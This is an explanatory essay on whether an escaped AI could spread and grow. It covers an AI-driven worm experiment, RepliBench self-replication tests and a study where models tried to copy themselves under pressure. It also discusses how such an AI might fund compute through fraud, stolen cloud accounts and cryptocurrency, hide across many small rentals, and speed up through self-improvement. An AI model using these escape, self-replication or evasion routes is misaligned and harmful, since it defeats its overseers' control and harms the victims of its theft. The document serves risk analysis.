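Guan and colleagues built an AI-driven worm and released it into a closed network of 33 virtual machines, designed to resemble a company's network. The machines included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices such as a camera, with many different flaws among them. The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU. The team repeated the experiment fifteen times, letting the worm run for seven days each time.

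On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and installed its own software on 20.4 of them. It took about five days to reach half the network. It spread much more slowly than Slammer because the model had to study each target and work out an attack, which took hundreds of model calls per machine.

Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to exploit a flaw succeeded. The others usually failed because the attack code contained a mistake. When one copy failed, others tried the same machine with slightly different reasoning, and often one of them got in. An AI that can keep trying may therefore spread even if most of its attempts fail.

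An AI-driven worm also has more potential targets than an ordinary one. Slammer depended on one flaw, so machines without it were safe. An AI-driven worm can attack any machine with a flaw it can find and use, so repairing one flaw does not stop it. The test by Guan and colleagues included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. The worm read the published descriptions of these flaws and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

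The worm's growth was roughly linear at first, at about three machines a day, and then slowed, rather than following the logistic curve. One likely reason is that the copies shared a limited supply of computing power. The researchers ran fifteen experiments at once on a shared pool of 30 GPUs, which limited each worm to about ten simultaneous requests to the model. As the worm spread, more copies had to wait for the same hardware, so b would have fallen as I rose. An AI in the wild would face a similar limit whenever it took over machines that had no accelerators, because those machines would extend its reach into a network without adding capacity to run its model.

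Because of the shared pool, the main experiment did not test whether the worm could move its own weights. In a separate test, the team gave the worm login details for machines with GPUs, and it set up a working copy of the model in 22 of 32 attempts. For the main runs, the researchers had also built tools that handled most of the installation, which explains why the worm installed its software on 88 per cent of the machines it controlled.

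The test conditions were again easier for the worm than real ones would be. Every machine had at least one flaw, every machine could reach every other, and there was no antivirus or active firewall. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding. A real attacker would probably want it to hide, which tends to slow a worm down because large file transfers and busy GPUs are easy to notice.

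### The steps before and after copying

The Palisade and worm experiments began with the weights already available and ended soon after the copies started running. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers a longer sequence. It tests whether an agent can get hold of the weights, obtain money or computing power, install a copy on new machines and keep access to those machines for a long time. It has 86 tasks of 20 kinds. In one, the agent has to sign up for a cloud computing account, and in another it has to get past a bank-style identity check with a forged document.

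The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. The scoring was generous, because one success in ten tries was enough to pass. If the tries are independent, a model with a 50 per cent chance of passing might succeed in only about 7 per cent of single attempts. A developer testing for danger has good reason to score this way, but an escaped AI might not get ten tries at stealing its weights before someone noticed. All the models failed the identity check and struggled with the more realistic protections around weights.

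Progress has been fast. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, followed 11 of the 20 tests over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power and weakest at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI judged that models were still unlikely to replicate in real conditions. Opus 4.6 came out two months later, and its results in the Palisade test suggest that installing a copy is no longer much of an obstacle, at least on a machine with the right hardware.

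AISI saw no model try to replicate without prompting. However, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that in a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025), more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they controlled a cluster of computers and came under pressure in their task. These models already had access to the machines, so they did not have to break in.

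Passing every test in RepliBench would not prove that an AI could do the whole sequence, because it would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. The tests are more informative when models fail them, because if an AI cannot get hold of its weights, it does not matter how quickly it could copy them.

### Small models on cheap devices

The argument that few machines can run a large model does not apply to small models. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports tests at Anthropic of how well small models could spread to household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

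Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, and that small self-replicating models might be possible soon after. This projection is based on simplified tests, and nobody has yet reported a population of such models in the wild.

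A population of this kind would grow slowly, because cheap devices take a long time to run even a small model. Zhou and Freeman expect it to take days to double. But the growth would be exponential, so the population could still become very large. If it doubled every three days, one copy could become a million in about two months, provided that there were enough vulnerable devices and nobody intervened. Nobody could switch it off from a central point, and unlike an ordinary worm, it could work out how to use a device it had never encountered before.

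Two months is long enough for governments and companies to respond, and a model that fits on a television box is far less capable than a general AI. Such an outbreak would be closer to the permanent nuisance that Barnett describes than to the start of a takeoff. A general AI with several terabytes of weights could use those devices to pass on messages or attack other machines, but they could not run copies of it.

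## How much computing power and money it could get outside the lab

An escaped AI can run only as many copies of itself as its accelerators can hold. It would have to rent, buy or steal those accelerators, and most accelerators already have users.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a large stock of computers that already exists when someone writes a program that can use them far better. The program can spread onto these machines without waiting for factories to build more. *Hard Takeoff* relies on an overhang large enough to multiply its AI's computing power by 10,000.

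Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made the more general argument in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If researchers have enough hardware for general AI but lack the right software, computers keep getting cheaper while they look for it. The later the software arrives, the more copies people can run on the first day. If hardware is the obstacle instead, the first general AI will need one of the largest computer systems in the world and will have little spare computing power to expand into.

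Today's AI is closer to the hardware-limited case. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI computing power, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI measures computing power against the H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, so a chip that can do twice as many operations per second counts as two H100-equivalents. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide. An AI that already had the use of all OpenAI's chips could therefore multiply its computing power only about ninefold by seizing every AI chip on Earth.

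The potential gain is much larger for a single copy. A copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 40 H100s, so 16 million H100s could hold 400,000 copies. But OpenAI's own chips could hold more than 40,000 copies of a model that size even if none escaped.

AI chips outside the labs are also busy. The *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, lists Nvidia's H100 chips as sold out for on-demand rental from February to April 2026. Demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). An escaped AI would mostly have to take chips from current users or outbid them.

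### Who holds the accelerators

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million of them were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI reports that the computing power manufacturers sell each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, total sales would exceed 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

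By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter. The owners of the remaining 29 per cent, or 5.8 million H100-equivalents, include SpaceX, Chinese firms, specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and a sizeable group that Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists only as "Other". The count of Chinese chips leaves out smuggled ones.

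Ownership is a poor guide to which chips an escaped AI could use. All of the five except Meta rent chips to other companies, so an intruder with a stolen customer account could use some of the best-protected hardware in the world. But much of the 5.8 million is in large data centres with full-time customers and security staff. The easiest chips to get are probably those of small hosting firms, universities and resellers, and nobody has a good count of them.

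### Why hacked home devices are not enough

Routers, cameras and cheap laptops have no chip that can run a large model. Gaming computers are more capable, but a high-end gaming card has about 24 gigabytes of memory, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 117 such cards.

An AI could split its model across machines in 117 homes, with each machine holding a few layers and sending its results to the next. To produce one token, which is a word or part of a word, the data must pass through all 117 machines. If each hop takes 30 milliseconds, a token takes 3.5 seconds and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about an hour.

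The chain could work on many answers at once, but home internet connections would then limit its total output. If each machine had to pass on 32 kilobytes per token, a plausible amount for a very large model, an upload speed of 20 megabits per second would allow about 80 tokens a second, shared among all the answers. The chain would also break whenever somebody switched off a computer, unless another machine held the same layers.

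A single gaming card can hold a smaller model, such as one with 32 billion parameters, which takes up about 20 gigabytes when compressed. Hacked home computers could therefore give an escaped AI many weaker assistants, but very little capacity to run its own weights.

### A budget for one copy

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a useful example because its size is public. It takes up 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight, so running one copy would take five servers, or 40 chips, leaving some memory for working data.

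EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an H100 chip rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Renting 40 chips would cost $110 an hour, or $960,000 a year, at the lower price and $1.24 million a year at the higher one.

Two servers of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with sixteen chips in all, could barely hold the same model. SemiAnalysis lists a rental price of $3.68 per chip per hour, while EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an "implied" price of $9.52 for late November. At those prices, renting sixteen chips would cost between about $0.5 million and $1.3 million a year. A million dollars a year per copy is a reasonable round figure.

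| Copies of a Kimi-sized model | H100s needed | Rent per year | Compared with OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $1 million | 0.002% |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | $1 billion | 2.3% |
| 100,000 | 4 million | $100 billion | 230% |

An AI that had to stay hidden could not afford to run 100,000 copies. Anthropic, one of the world's largest buyers of computing power, was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Small models are far cheaper, but 100,000 copies of Qwen3.6-27B, each running on one H100 at $24,000 a year, would still cost $2.4 billion a year.

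One copy of the AI can do many jobs at once, so the cost per worker is only a fraction of the cost of the copy. A chip spends much of the time it takes to produce a token reading the model's weights from memory, and it can use the same reading for dozens of separate tasks. If one copy ran 50 agents at once (an assumed number), each agent would cost about $2.20 an hour. That is far below a programmer's wage, which is the main reason to think an escaped AI could support itself.

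### Earning the rent

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI system that pays for its own operation without continuing human help. It breaks even when

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is the AI's expected revenue over some period. The costs on the right are, in order, running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Failed attempts can be a large cost. If an agent costs $2.20 an hour and half its jobs earn nothing, the successful ones must bring in $4.40 for each hour of work to break even.

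Qu and colleagues argue that the parts of such a system already exist. Anyone with the key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it, whereas a bank must verify a person's identity before opening an account. Some services already sell servers and model output for cryptocurrency, and new payment systems let software pay other software directly.

In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) wrote a program that manages money in this way and tested it in a simulation. Each copy of the program ran on a rented server, shared video files and held its own Bitcoin. Every twelve hours it decided whether to extend its lease, rent a server for a new copy or do nothing. With the standard settings, it made a new copy only if it would still have enough money for 90 days afterwards, and it gave that copy 40 per cent of its remaining Bitcoin. A copy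 with less than two days left on its lease sent its money to the copy with the most money that it could find.

Starting with €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers and ran out of money on day 153. With a simulated income, it kept between 40 and 80 servers running for 510 days. Because the test assumed this income, the result shows only that a program can handle the accounts. The servers were also cheap, ordinary ones, and the same €10,000 would rent 40 H100 GPUs for only about four days.

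There is less evidence that agents can earn the money. One agent that Qu and colleagues mention wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, enough to rent one H100 for 73 hours. They also cite a 2025 test in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of a set of freelance projects. Agents have improved so much since then that the result is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

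AI companies' revenue is better evidence that the work has value. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of demand for coding and other agent work. An escaped AI would have to sell similar work without a known name, and usually through an account belonging to a real person. North Korean operatives have shown that this is possible by getting remote IT jobs at more than 320 companies and using AI for much of the work. However, they needed helpers in the United States to keep laptops running so that they seemed to be there.

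Some people might give the AI money. The investor Marc Andreessen donated $50,000 to Truth Terminal, an AI with a social media following that later became a millionaire on paper through a cryptocurrency linked to it. His donation would pay to run one copy of an AI the size of Kimi for 19 days. But Truth Terminal was a novelty and a kind of performance art, and donors would probably be less generous if many AIs were asking for money.

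### Fraud and theft

Human cybercrime gives a sense of how much an escaped AI might steal. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024. If an AI took all of that and spent it on chips, it could run about 17,000 Kimi-sized copies for a year, or fewer than 900 with 5 per cent of the money. The FBI total leaves out many unreported crimes, but it includes money that criminals lose to middlemen or that the authorities recover.

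In 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in a single theft, which would pay for more than 1,500 copies of the AI for a year. They laundered $160 million within 48 hours, but that was only about a tenth of the total, and everyone in the industry was watching the rest.

AI also makes fraud cheaper. In one experiment, fully automated phishing messages worked as well as those of human experts at about a thirtieth of the cost. Total takings would rise by much less than thirtyfold, because criminals would compete for the same victims and banks would tighten their checks. So far, polls that Epoch AI ran with the polling company Ipsos in June and September 2026 have found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls would miss thefts from companies, though, which involve the largest sums.

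### Getting hold of the chips

An AI with money still has to find someone who will rent it computing power. The large cloud companies check customers' identities and limit how much a new account can use. Long contracts usually require a registered company and a credit check, and often a large advance payment. Hosts that accept cryptocurrency require less information from customers but have less computing power to rent. One of them, Hyperbolic, has advertised hundreds of H100 GPUs, enough for perhaps ten or twenty copies of a Kimi-sized model if nobody else were using them.

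The AI could instead buy chips and pay people to install them. This would give it hardware that no cloud company could switch off, but it would have to trust the people it hired. They could steal the chips, go to the police or demand more money once they worked out who their employer was.

An AI that is good at hacking could steal computing time instead of renting it. Criminals already use stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency and run AI models at the owners' expense. But owners notice the sudden rise in their bills and close the accounts, so the AI would have to keep breaking into new ones. Breaking into accounts with 125 eight-chip servers between them every day would give it 1,000 H100 chips a day. If it kept each chip for ten days on average, it would hold 10,000 at a time, or 0.6 per cent of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

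### Could it compete with legitimate buyers?

The scarcity of accelerators limits how large an escaped AI can grow more than whether it can survive. The AI would have to compete for chips with very rich companies. During the shortage in spring 2026, H100 rents rose by 40 per cent as AI companies rushed to secure capacity, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Even an escaped AI with plenty of money might have found nothing to rent on demand. But a shortage is a much smaller obstacle to a buyer that needs 400 chips than to one that needs 400,000. Contracts end and customers go bankrupt, so a small buyer willing to pay well over the usual price could probably find some chips.

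An escaped AI would also lack economies of scale. A large company has engineers who get more work out of each chip and enough customers to keep its chips busy day and night, so it can sell AI work at prices that would make an escaped AI lose money. Most people who try to make easy money by running an AI model face the same problem, because thousands of others can run that model too.

An escaped AI has no salaries to pay and can do its own engineering. It can buy output from an open-weight model by the token, at prices kept low by the host's economies of scale, and save its own chips for work the open model can't do. It can also make money from crime, where legitimate companies don't compete.

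The AI would have the best chance of making money if it were better than anything its rivals could use. If it escaped before its developer released it, customers could not buy the same ability elsewhere. But Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in hacking ability, so rivals would probably catch up within a year or so unless the AI improved itself. A weaker open-weight model that somebody set loose would not have this head start.

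The third difficulty is that money and contracts leave records. Bitcoin transactions are public, cloud companies keep logs, and landlords and electricity suppliers know where large groups of chips are. But the AI could spread its activity over hundreds of accounts and tolerate losing some if it replaced them quickly enough. Small groups with separate money and suppliers would be hard to find, as police know from human criminal networks.

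But such groups stay hidden by staying small. A thousand Kimi-sized copies need 40,000 H100s and a billion dollars a year. Split into groups of 40 chips, they would need a thousand separate rentals, each with a plausible customer and a source of funds, and a single careless payment could link several of them. More copies can do more to hide the operation, but they also leave more for investigators to find. How well governments could cut off the payments and chips depends on how much they are willing to disrupt ordinary customers.

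### A rough share of a leading lab's computing power

The rough estimates below use these figures to compare an escaped AI with a leading laboratory. They assume that the AI spends all its net income on renting H100s at $2.74 an hour, keeps its rented chips all year and has no willing host such as a government or a large company. The incomes and the numbers of stolen chips are guesses informed by the scale of human cybercrime.

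| Case | Income per year | Stolen H100s held at any time | Total H100s | Kimi-sized copies | Share of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $10 million | 0 | 400 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Middle | $300 million | 5,000 | 17,500 | 440 | 1% |
| High | $2 billion | 20,000 | 103,000 | 2,600 | 6% |

In the low case, the AI operates like a moderately successful criminal group and rents computing power from hosts with few checks. In the middle case, it nets a fifth of the amount stolen from Bybit each year. In the high case, it would have to take in more than the full Bybit amount every year, and nearly all of that money would have to reach suppliers who deliver the chips. This seems unlikely for an AI at roughly human level.

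Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it did so again in 2026, the middle case would fall to about a quarter of one per cent and the high case to 1.5 per cent. The comparison also overstates how much the escaped AI could do with its chips, because chips scattered among many hosts are much less useful for training than the same number in one building, which affects how fast it could do research.

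The estimate would be far too low if the AI gained access to a large data centre whose owner didn't notice or didn't object. One customer account with access to 100,000 H100s would immediately put it in the high case, for as long as the access lasted. A government that wanted a powerful AI of its own could offer it more computing power for longer.

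## Fast and slow takeoff: whether AI research by AI speeds itself up

An AI that does AI research can improve its own software without more chips. If each improvement brings the next one sooner, its ability could rise steeply on the same hardware. If ideas get harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them, progress slows and people have years to respond. Researchers were debating this long before AI could do research, and the argument is the same whether the AI runs in its developer's data centre or has escaped.

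### A model of the feedback

Economists often describe research with an equation for how fast a technology improves. For AI software, it is:

growth rate of A = c × L^p × A^(−q)

A is software quality, measured by how much work a fixed set of chips can do. If a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability, A has doubled. L is research effort, and c is a constant that sets the starting pace. The exponent p measures returns to effort. If p were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the pace of progress, but p is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent q measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

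While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it on fixed hardware, L rises in proportion to A, because better software means more AI researchers on the same chips. Replacing L with A gives:

growth rate of A = c × A^(p − q)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if p is greater than q, and slows down if q is greater. Each doubling of A takes 2^(q − p) times as long as the one before. When p − q is 0.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, and when it is −0.2, each takes 15 per cent more. The table uses an assumed time of six months for the first doubling.

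| p − q | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 months | 3.4 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 6 months | 10.4 months | 20.9 months | 121 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. If p − q is 0.2, the equation reaches infinity after 46 months. No real process could become infinite, so p can exceed q only until the software approaches some limit.

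How long a takeoff lasts depends on how long the first doubling takes and how many doublings are needed, as well as on whether growth speeds up. Starting from a six-month doubling, even the accelerating case takes almost three years to reach a thousandfold improvement. If the first doubling took one month, the accelerating case would need less than six months and the decelerating case only 20 months. Nobody knows how many doublings separate a general AI from one far beyond human ability.

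### Estimating p and q

Nobody can measure p and q directly, but history gives some evidence about their ratio. If a technology improves at a steady rate for a long time, the growth in research effort must be just enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Then p times the growth rate of L equals q times the growth rate of A, so p/q equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, calls this ratio r. If r is above 1, the feedback accelerates.

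In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that doubling the density of a computer chip took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Over that period, density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of density (r was about 5). If better chips had supplied the extra chip designers in proportion, chip progress would have sped up, so the rise in effort is not strong evidence for a slow takeoff.

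The calculation is much less certain for AI software, because companies keep their best algorithms secret. Suppose a company's research effort, counting both people and computing power, grows fourfold a year (two doublings). Then r would be about 1.7 if its algorithms became ten times as efficient each year (3.3 doublings), but only about 0.8 if they became three times as efficient (1.6 doublings). Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains. Both rates of improvement are plausible, so the historical record doesn't settle the dispute.

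Past gains may also overstate what an AI could achieve on fixed hardware. Some algorithms help a large training run much more than a small one, so they look better each time a company builds a larger model. In Davidson's invented example, new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient as last year's on this year's larger training run, but only 2.5 times as efficient on a run of last year's size. A correction of that size would reduce r by about a quarter, enough to bring a value of 1.2 below the threshold. Davidson expects the real correction to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time.

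### The case for a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky's case relies heavily on human evolution. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same basic design, yet only humans have built spacecraft. Yudkowsky concludes that fairly small improvements to a mind can greatly increase what it can achieve, and he sees no sign that these gains stop near the human level. An AI could also study its own design before changing it, which evolution could not do.

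Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the argument as a fraction. A system's rate of improvement equals the "optimisation power" applied to improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. These correspond roughly to L^p and A^q. At first, people supply most of the optimisation power, which grows slowly. After a "crossover" point, the AI supplies most of it, so every gain in ability also speeds up the research. Progress then stays slow only if recalcitrance rises just as quickly. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might be low near the human level, for example if a single missing insight were holding back an otherwise capable system.

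Neither argument gives a value for r. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate r from past progress in algorithms. They concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI fully automates AI research.

Forethought's later paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that better software alone would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20 per cent that it would fit in more than ten years' progress. Legislatures would find it very hard to keep up with three years of progress in one, but that is far slower than the takeoff in hours or days that some early writers imagined.

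### The case for a slow takeoff

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on this subject in 2008, argued that technology advances mainly through many small improvements. In his view, intelligence is a large collection of useful methods and knowledge, and no single insight supplies more than a small part of it. An AI that improved one part of its design would still have the others to work on.

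Recent AI development supports Hanson's account of how progress happens. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which describes how the company uses its own models, says that most progress is incremental and that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. But Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion to Hanson's. It argues that a field that advances in small steps may be especially easy to automate, because AI is already good at trying a change, seeing what breaks and fixing it.

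Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a different argument for gradual change in the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), which introduced the test of whether world output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at improving itself, somebody will probably build one that is mediocre at it. People will use that one immediately, so AI will already have changed the world a great deal by the time its successor arrives. Christiano did not think this would make AI less disruptive, because a slow takeoff in this sense brings large effects sooner, starting with the weaker systems.

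Christiano also answered the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution did not select for the ability to build spacecraft, so it could leave a large gain untouched for millions of years. AI companies constantly look for such gains and would probably find smaller versions first. Yudkowsky replied that world output could be a poor warning sign, because regulation and slow-moving industries could keep AI from affecting the economy much until very late. If so, ability could rise quickly inside AI companies while economic statistics hardly changed.

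Events since then fit parts of both views. AI that is mediocre at AI research came first, as Christiano expected, and it was already speeding up some of the work in 2025. But world output still grows by around 3 per cent a year, and at that rate it would take about 23 years to double.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues for a slow takeoff mainly on the basis of diminishing returns. Research fields tend to need more effort for each advance as they mature, and exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in the ratings of chess programs. The history of chips weakens the first point, since r can be well above 1 even when ideas are getting much harder to find. The second point relies on ratings, which have no natural units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI ability guarantees that one extra point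 always means the same amount of improvement. A linear rise in a rating could therefore hide either rising or falling returns. Thorstad is more convincing when he asks for strong evidence that growth will keep speeding up across many doublings, because a high r today could fall once researchers had found the easier improvements.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people often confuse advances in AI methods with their effects on the world. Hospitals, banks and governments take years to adopt a technology, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and some knowledge comes only from using a system. They also doubt that more research automatically leads to more progress. The number of AI papers has grown rapidly, but researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas.

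AI companies can avoid much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe by using a new model in their own research the day they finish training it. Their argument applies better to the rest of the economy. Even Anthropic, which takes self-improvement seriously, accepts that researchers can't use more intelligence to quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use. A takeoff could therefore be fast in software and slow in medicine or manufacturing. That would leave many institutions unchanged, including those that would have to respond if something went wrong.

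### Whether chips would hold the research back

AI systems that do research need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. The simple model leaves this out because it treats all research effort as a single quantity, L. If the number of these systems rose a thousandfold while the chips available for experiments stayed the same, most of the systems might spend their time waiting for results.

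A common way to account for experiments is to assume that thinking and computing power matter equally, so that effective research effort is the square root of their product. If the AI workforce grows in proportion to A and the chips for experiments stay fixed, effective effort grows with the square root of A. Growth then speeds up only if r is above 2, rather than above 1. With an r of 1.7, the company in the earlier example would see its growth slow down.

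How much a limited supply of chips would slow AI research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. If it is above 1, enough extra thought can replace experiments, perhaps because cleverer researchers choose better ones. If it is below 1, a fixed number of chips eventually caps the speed of progress, however many researchers there are. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that an elasticity above 1 is one of two conditions for an intelligence explosion in its model. The other concerns how quickly researchers use up the easier ideas.

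Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of the calculation. In one, thinking could replace computing power quite easily. In the other, which took account of how large the leading models had become, research needed both. With only four companies and ten years of data, neither answer is reliable, but the disagreement shows why the size of experiments matters. Eth and Davidson reply to the bottleneck argument that if small experiments are good enough, better algorithms reduce the computing power each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them every year. If researchers can only learn what they need from experiments the size of the latest model, the computing power needed for each experiment doesn't fall in the same way.

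The parts of research that AI can't speed up cause a similar problem, known in computing as Amdahl's law. If AI made 80 per cent of research instantaneous and left the other 20 per cent unchanged, research would go only five times as fast. Anthropic met one such limit when its engineers could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, and it responded by having Claude review code too. This shows how companies can get around a bottleneck, though a shortage of chips would be harder to fix.

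### How much AI research AI already does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it, so another method could give quite a different number.

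Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, AI doing that share instantly, with no help on the rest, would make the work as a whole only about 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger gain would have to come from AI helping with work that people still led. The estimate supports a fast takeoff mainly because the share rose so quickly. But the remaining work probably includes the hardest parts, so extending the trend from those six months in a straight line could easily give too early a date for full automation.

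Anthropic tests each new model on one part of AI research by giving it code that trains a small AI and asking it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that real training would not speed up nearly this much, but on a task with a fixed goal and a clear score, Mythos Preview did far better than a person.

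Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' work when a researcher had made a bad choice, and asked models to suggest a better step without seeing what happened next. A second model rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the human choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time. The models could often spot a bad decision, but they weren't yet better than good researchers at their best.

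In another project, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. In about a week, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97 per cent of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models. This is good evidence that AI can do research once people have chosen a problem and a way to score the results, but weaker evidence that it can run a research programme.

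### From faster researchers to faster progress

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what it would be without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Employees are poor judges of this, however. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions difficult to answer accurately.

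Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that researchers would have to become four to nine times as productive for AI progress to double in speed. Progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Discovering algorithms takes both labour and experiments, and if these matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that number. The range of four to nine also allows for some uncertainty. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace for several months might require labour to speed up about tenfold.

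Other estimates are lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* includes a guess that making researchers about five times as fast would double progress. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, speeding up engineering alone by a factor of 1.6 made overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour. These estimates all depend heavily on how much experiments matter, the same uncertainty that makes Whitfill and Wu's two calculations differ.

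### Whether progress has sped up

The best public evidence on the overall speed-up comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models on tasks with clear answers about twice as fast as before. In August, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

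METR measured Anthropic's progress using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Anthropic's best score had been rising by about 15 points a year, and from October 2025 it rose by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier pace (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

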